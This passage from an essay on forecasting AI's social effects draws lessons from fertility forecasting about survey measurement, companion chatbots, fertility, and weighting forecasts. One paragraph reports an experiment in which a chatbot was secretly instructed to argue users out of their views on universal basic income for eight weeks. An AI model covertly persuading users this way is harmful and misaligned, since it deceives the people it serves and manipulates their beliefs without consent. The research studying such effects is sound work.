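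Students may have turned away from computing independently after reading the same news about hiring, or they may have followed friends who switched to other subjects. Both explanations fit the same enrolment totals but lead to different forecasts. Enrolment should recover when hiring improves if students respond only to the job market, but it could keep falling for some time afterwards if they are copying one another. To test for copying, researchers could compare students whose older schoolmates had recently abandoned computing with similar students in the same state whose schoolmates had not, since both groups would face much the same job market.

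The fall might also reverse. Students who started in 2026 will mostly graduate around 2030. If employers still want as many programmers by then, a smaller class will face less competition and earn more, which will attract more students. Economists call this a cobweb cycle. Someone who extended the latest fall for four more years would expect computing to have about 41% fewer undergraduates than it has now, and could miss the reversal.

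However, a recovery depends on employers still wanting programmers, which AI has put in doubt. Easterlin used similar reasoning to forecast a baby boom that did not happen.

### Products people would prefer not to exist

The parents who would pay for AI but would rather no student had it resemble many users of social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. For people who used TikTok or Instagram, the economists measured three amounts, each for a period of four weeks:

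1. The payment a student would need to deactivate their own account while everyone else stayed.
2. The payment the student would need if the other participants at their university were being paid to leave too.
3. The amount the student would pay, or would need to receive, for all the participants to leave together.

The students knew their answers could have real consequences, because the economists had promised to carry out the joint deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

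| Average for active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The first row is what economists usually measure, and it makes TikTok look valuable. But it compares using TikTok with being left out while everyone else uses it. The two measures are related as follows:

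value of using it when others do = value of its existing at all − value of being left out

For TikTok, the left side is $55 and the value of its existing is −$24, so the value of being left out must be −$79. On average, these students would have been better off if TikTok didn't exist, but they used it because quitting alone would have been worse. When the economists included students who didn't use TikTok, the average payment to close it on campus rose from $24 to $43, according to Brookings' *Product market traps in social media*.

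The economists repeated the experiment with map apps, in case the students just disliked technology companies or the method produced negative values for any product. The students wanted to keep the map apps. The dollar amounts are less reliable for the wider population, because only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Instagram users also thought the joint deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening.

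The experiment with parents comes closest to repeating this for AI, but it covers only half of the method. Parents put a price on having AI when other families have it, whereas their wish that no student had it was a yes-or-no answer that cost them nothing. In a small follow-up with 200 parents, most said they would not let their child use AI if other children did not. This fits the idea of a trap, but it too is only a survey answer.

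A full test would pay students to give up AI, first individually and then as a group. It would be harder to run than the original because researchers can check whether someone has deactivated a TikTok account, but can't as easily check whether someone has stopped using AI now that search engines and word processors include it. The results would probably also differ by use. Where rank matters, as in exams or job applications, one person's use of AI can hurt others. Asking a chatbot to explain a letter from the hospital is more like using a map app, because it leaves nobody else worse off.

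Traps speed up adoption and can keep it high for years, but they also make a sudden reversal possible. A parent who won't be the only one to give up AI may vote to ban it in schools. Forecasters wouldn't see this coming in sales or user numbers, because people in a trap keep buying and using the product until the rule changes. To judge whether heavy use will last, forecasters could ask users both how often they use the product and whether they would support a ban.

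### Companion chatbots

Some people use chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support. American teenagers seem more open to this than adults. The expert panel's starting figure for adults who use chatbots this way daily was about 6%. In a 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation, 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap between adults and teenagers may be smaller than it looks.

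OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 adults, published as *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

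People who used the chatbot by voice seemed at first to be less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Those who discussed personal matters were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. In every group, the people who used the chatbot most were lonelier and spent less time with others.

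That last finding does not show that chatbots make people lonely. The researchers chose the type of chatbot and the topic but not how long people talked beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have talked more. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one.

The trial treated each person separately, so it provides no evidence about imitation. If people are ashamed of having an AI companion, fewer may try one and fewer still may admit it. But if someone's friends spend their evenings talking to chatbots, that person may have fewer people to meet and more reason to use one too. And if using an AI companion comes to be seen as a sign that a person can't make friends, people who now use them openly may stop. These effects could slow, speed up or reverse the spread of companion chatbots, and nobody has measured which is strongest. The panel's companionship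 forecasts will also be hard to score, because a higher figure might partly mean that people had become less embarrassed to answer.

### Possible effects on partnership and births

A few demographers have begun to ask whether AI will change how many people form couples and have children. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, proposes four ways it could. All four are hypotheses, and most could either raise or lower these numbers.

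| Route | How it might raise births | How it might lower births |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Better pay in jobs that AI complements, more flexible hours | Lost jobs, longer hours, closer monitoring |
| Fertility treatment | Higher success rates, perhaps cheaper treatment | None proposed, but richer couples may benefit most |
| Dating apps | Easier to find a partner with similar views on family life | Harder for people with less education to find a partner |
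| Social media feeds | Unclear | Unclear |

The evidence comes mainly from earlier technologies. Adserà cites research finding that industrial robots in the United States worsened men's job prospects, made men less attractive as husbands and shifted births outside marriage. AI may not repeat this pattern, because it affects office jobs, many of which women hold. An International Monetary Fund report found that women are more exposed to AI than men, but also stand to gain more from it.

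AI could also reduce housework. In one survey, 65 AI researchers in Britain and Japan estimated that within ten years machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work, with 44% for housework and 28% for caring for others. Like Frey and Osborne's estimate for paid jobs, this covers only what machines could do. Less housework might make it easier to have a child, but the fall in Nordic fertility is a reason not to expect a large effect.

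Online dating has been the most common way for American couples to meet since 2013, so better matching could affect many people. In Germany, highly educated women had higher marriage rates when they met partners online and lower ones when they met them offline, but women who date online may also differ in other ways. Adserà's main concern is inequality. If apps increasingly pair people with similar education, well-educated couples may have the children they want while others struggle to find a partner. The national birth rate could then stay the same while differences between groups grew.

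Dating and social media are also the routes where imitation could matter most. If AI-selected videos made parenthood look slightly more expensive or lonely, a social multiplier could enlarge the resulting fall in births, just as it could enlarge a rise if the videos made parenthood look more appealing. Until researchers have measured at least one of these routes, AI is a reason for fertility forecasters to widen their prediction intervals, but not to move the central forecast.

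## Where the comparison with AI holds and what forecasters can do

Forecasters of AI's social effects have a harder job than demographers. Everyone agrees on what counts as a birth, the UN has decades of birth rates for some 200 countries, and a birth is the same event it was in 1950. People dispute how to measure AI's social effects, the records are short, and AI itself changes every few months. Forecasters therefore shouldn't apply numbers from fertility forecasting, such as the size of a typical error, to AI. Demographers' mistakes are easier to generalize, because a forecaster in any field can assume a return to an old level or ignore repeated errors.

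### Disputed measures

Anyone can check a population forecast against the next census. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1982) contrasted such forecasts with those about the structure of society. To judge what Karl Marx forecast about class struggle, a critic has to establish what he predicted and then decide what happened.

Surveys count the people who use AI at work, which seems to make AI use easier to score, but their results differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve, compared three of these surveys at the end of 2025.

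| What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any kind of AI | 78% |

All four figures could be right, because about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers and are the most likely to use AI. But a forecast that "half of American business" will use AI by 2027 had either already come true or was far from coming true, depending on which figure is used.

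The wording of survey questions also affects measured AI adoption. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", which leaves out marketing and accounting. In November it began asking about any business function, and the measured share rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Several early papers had treated the low figures, which partly reflected the narrower question, as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

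Companionship is even harder to measure. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Surveys of American adults, including Elon University's, give very different figures depending on the question. Even a perfect count would not show whether AI companions add to human friendships or replace them, which is the more important question and one Gallup's researchers could not answer.

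### Short records and a changing cause

The Census Bureau has asked firms about AI only since September 2023 and has used a broader question for about a year. With that question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Researchers have tracked workers' use of generative AI since August 2024.

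The comparison with fertility holds rather well here, because demographers also had few examples of what they most needed to predict. Models based mostly on European cases of very low fertility produced wrong forecasts for East Asia. People forecasting AI's effect on family life in 2040 have even fewer examples to learn from.

A bigger difference is that AI itself keeps changing. In 2023 "using AI" usually meant asking a chatbot a question, but by 2026 it could mean leaving a software agent to work for hours. A study of how chatbots affected students or office workers may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of agents. The causes of low fertility also change, but biology and the ages of people already alive limit how fast births can respond. Nothing comparable limits AI, and the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years, according to Pew figures in TechSpot's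 *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

AI's faster pace does help forecasters learn sooner. A demographer may wait 25 years to find out how many children a cohort has had, while someone forecasting next year's AI use can check the result in a year.

### Exposure and effect

A demographer can multiply a birth rate by the number of women and get the number of births. But multiplying the effect of one AI conversation by the number of conversations can give a badly wrong total, as a recent experiment on political persuasion shows.

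In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four ordinary weeks, they gave some people a version with hidden instructions for the next eight weeks. It was told to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income afterward.

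The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason is that basic income never came up in conversation for four in ten people with the covert version, although the researchers had picked a topic close to work and money. This explains only part of the gap, because the effect was still only 0.068 after Velez and colleagues adjusted for the people who never received the argument. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they didn't change their minds any more. Someone who had doubled the effect of one open conversation would have predicted a shift of 0.72, about twenty times the actual shift.

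The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a separate test on the same platform, an effect on people's views of social media shrank by about 40% in three weeks. The main experiment also covered only one issue, and its covert version was deliberately restrained. A company that trained a model to persuade people might have a larger effect.

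Effects can also grow faster than exposure if people copy one another. So a forecaster needs to know how strong an effect is when it occurs, how often it occurs in ordinary life, and whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. Nobody knows all three for AI companions. The best trial of chatbots and loneliness lasted four weeks, so extrapolating its results to twenty years would be a mistake.

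### Sumner's event horizon

The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, doubts that anyone can forecast social trends once AI dominates the economy. He sketches three futures. AI progress may slow sharply. It may stop short of superintelligence but still produce billions of robots that do almost every job. Or superintelligence may arrive and take the world in a direction he can't imagine.

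Sumner thinks fertility could go either way in the robot future. People might have even fewer children because they have so many other things to enjoy. Or technology might make children cheap and easy to raise, and large families might give people without jobs a purpose. His example from China suggests that forecasters can know about a large cause in advance and still not know the direction of its effect. China's birth rate rose after the government introduced the one-child policy in 1980, and stayed above its 1980 level until 1993.

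He is right that past data contain no period like this. The UN assumes in all 2,000 of its simulated futures that fertility will keep behaving roughly as it has since 1950. If a forecaster trusts the UN's 80% interval in an ordinary future but gives the robot future a 20% chance, the interval's guaranteed coverage falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, because it may never hold in the robot future.

But this is a reason to use wider intervals and make separate forecasts for each future, rather than to give up forecasting. Sumner gives no date for the horizon, and he leans towards thinking superintelligence may not be possible soon. A council deciding in 2026 about a school still needs a forecast for 2036. Sumner accepts much the same point about public debt, since he thinks governments should not budget as if AI will make them rich.

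### Publishing a case with no return

Parliament's budget office, not Statistics Korea, calculated what would happen if fertility didn't rebound. A statistics agency can avoid this gap by always publishing a case in which the fertility rate never returns to its old level. Similarly, if a model of AI's effects has a recovery in employment built in, forecasters should also publish a version in which employment doesn't recover.

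An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10% of adults use an AI companion every week. One forecaster thinks the novelty will wear off and use will drift back towards 5%, with nine-tenths of the gap remaining each year (ρ = 0.9, in the UN's notation). Another expects no change. A third expects use to follow a logistic curve, which rises quickly at first and then levels off, in this case at 60%. With *t* as the number of years, the two moving paths are

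return: 5 + 5 × 0.9ᵗ

growth: 60 ÷ (1 + 5 × e^(−0.25*t*))

| Assumption | After 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return towards 5% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| No change | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Growth towards 60% | 12.3% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 42.5% |

The three forecasters agree on the current figure, but after ten years the highest forecast, about 43%, is more than six times the lowest. The long-run level each one assumes determines the forecast, as it did for a country with a TFR of 1.3.

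### Updating the weights

A forecaster who can't choose between these paths can give each a weight and let new data change it:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the survey result if that path is right

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the forecaster rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Suppose survey results scatter around the true figure with a standard deviation of 2 points, and three yearly surveys give 11%, 13% and 16%.

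| | Return | No change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the survey finds 11% | 31% | 36% | 33% |
| After it finds 13% | 12% | 31% | 57% |
| After it finds 16% | Under 1% | 1% | 99% |

The first survey hardly changes anything, so it is reasonable for forecasters not to react to one year's figure. By the third survey, it would be hard to justify still expecting a return.

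The 99% compares only these three paths. A curve that grows faster at first (0.42 a year) but levels off at 20% gives 12.1%, 14.0% and 15.6% for the same years. It fits the surveys even better, yet reaches only about 20% after ten years. Three years of data can be enough to show that use is growing, but it takes much longer to tell where it will level off.

The biologist Raymond Pearl used a logistic curve to forecast the American population. His forecast for 1930 differed from the census count by less than the census's own margin of error, and Keyfitz (1984) recalls in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* how much confidence this produced. During the 1930s, population forecasts repeatedly proved too high, sometimes within two or three years, and in the 1940s and 1950s they were too low. Pearl's curve levelled off just below 200 million people, a total the country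 passed in the 1960s.

A change in the survey question can also mislead the forecaster. Suppose true use stays at 10% and the first two surveys find that, so the weight on growth falls to about 1%. If the agency then broadens its question and the result jumps to 17%, as happened with American firms, the weight on growth rises to 91% even though behaviour hasn't changed. Asking the old and new questions side by side for a year or two would prevent this.

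### Stating the likely error

In 1981 Keyfitz argued that demographers are no more to blame for getting the population 20 years ahead wrong than geologists are for failing to predict an earthquake. But he said they do owe one another and the public a warning of how large their error is likely to be, in a passage quoted in *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?* (Lutz and Goldstein, 2004).

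Keyfitz took his own advice. He compared about 1,000 forecasts with what happened and calculated from their errors that the United States had roughly a two in three chance of having between 255 and 323 million people in 2020. The census that year counted 331 million. About one in three such ranges should miss, so this miss doesn't discredit the method, and readers knew in advance how unsure he was.

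High and low variants don't meet this standard because they have no probabilities. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes how scientists advising the International Whaling Commission rejected a similar set of scenarios in 1991. They later recommended a catch limit with only a 5% chance of exceeding the number of whales the population could replace.

The right estimate to use depends on which mistake would be worse. Replacing a closed school is expensive, so Raftery suggests that a council deciding whether to close one look at a high estimate of future enrolment, such as one with only a 10% chance of being exceeded. A university considering closing its computing department after the recent fall in enrolment should probably do the same.

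AI forecasters don't have a thousand past errors to learn from, but they can publish a range, explain that it rests on judgement, and replace it with one based on their own errors once they have made enough forecasts. In *Forecasting Population in an Uncertain World*, the demographer Ronald Lee (2025) also recommends methods that bring in outside information, because recent decades have produced so many surprises. For AI, that information could include how quickly people adopted earlier technologies.

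### Benchmarks and a public record

Testing forecasts on past data against a few simple rules would have exposed the problem with the UN's original long-run fertility level early on. One of those rules should be to assume that nothing changes. Even the best back-test of fertility models left out that comparison.

Forecasts of AI adoption have already had one small back-test. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared the share of American firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that later did. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and has recently been about as fast as expected. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. Two years later, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI and just over 21% did.

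The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that the expectations were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use. But use was low and changing slowly. It rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. At that rate, about 1.6 points every six months, someone who had predicted no change might have done about as well.

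Forecasters should also keep a public list of all their forecasts, dull as well as bold, with the date, the exact question, the range and the reasons for each. Anyone who put Japan's or South Korea's old fertility projections side by side could see the repeated overestimates.

### Separating forecasters from interests

Keyfitz thought it strange that the Social Security Administration made its own population forecasts, and compared this to auditing one's own books.

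Keyfitz gave another example that is closer to AI. In 1975 an official American handbook forecast that electricity use would rise from 8,902 kilowatt-hours per person in 1973 to 22,442 in 1990. The forecast was a strong argument for building power stations, although prices were already rising and people were insulating their homes. Actual use in 1990 was about 12,000. Keyfitz did not accuse the industry of influencing the forecast, but he wanted people who used the forecast to be able to rule that out.

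Independence alone is not enough, since the UN also overestimated American fertility and AI companies know things that outsiders don't. It would be sensible for companies to supply data on how people use their systems, and for a statistics office or a university to choose the assumptions about jobs and families. As Kashin and colleagues suggested for Social Security, the people choosing the assumptions should not yet know how the results would affect a company's sales or a government's budget.

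### Early signals

Japan's 1992 method left marriage out, although a fall in marriages there gives some warning of a fall in births.

Firms' plans may work similarly for AI. At the start of 2025, about 9% of American firms planned to use AI within six months, and Allen found that actual use was in line with those plans by the end of June. But answers to the same question were misleading in 2023, and they only predict use, not its effects. For effects on jobs, forecasters could watch advertisements for trainees and the subjects students choose. For companionship, they could survey the same people every year and check whether those who start using a chatbot then see their friends less.

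Forecasters would have to test each signal before relying on it. Marriage is a useful signal because demographers know how births follow it, but it would stop being useful if more couples had children without marrying.

### The risk of overcorrecting

After several false rebounds, a forecaster may start predicting further decline every time. That rule would have missed South Korea's rise in 2024 and 2025, and extending recent trends did worst in the fertility back-test. AI forecasters could make the same mistake if they see how badly most people underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and conclude that its social effects will also come early. Hinton's advice about radiologists is a reason to be careful about that conclusion.

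Weights help here because they can move in either direction. After a miss, the forecaster should put less weight on a return to the old level, but never reduce it to zero. Each update multiplies the old weight, so a weight of zero stays at zero however strongly later data support that possibility.
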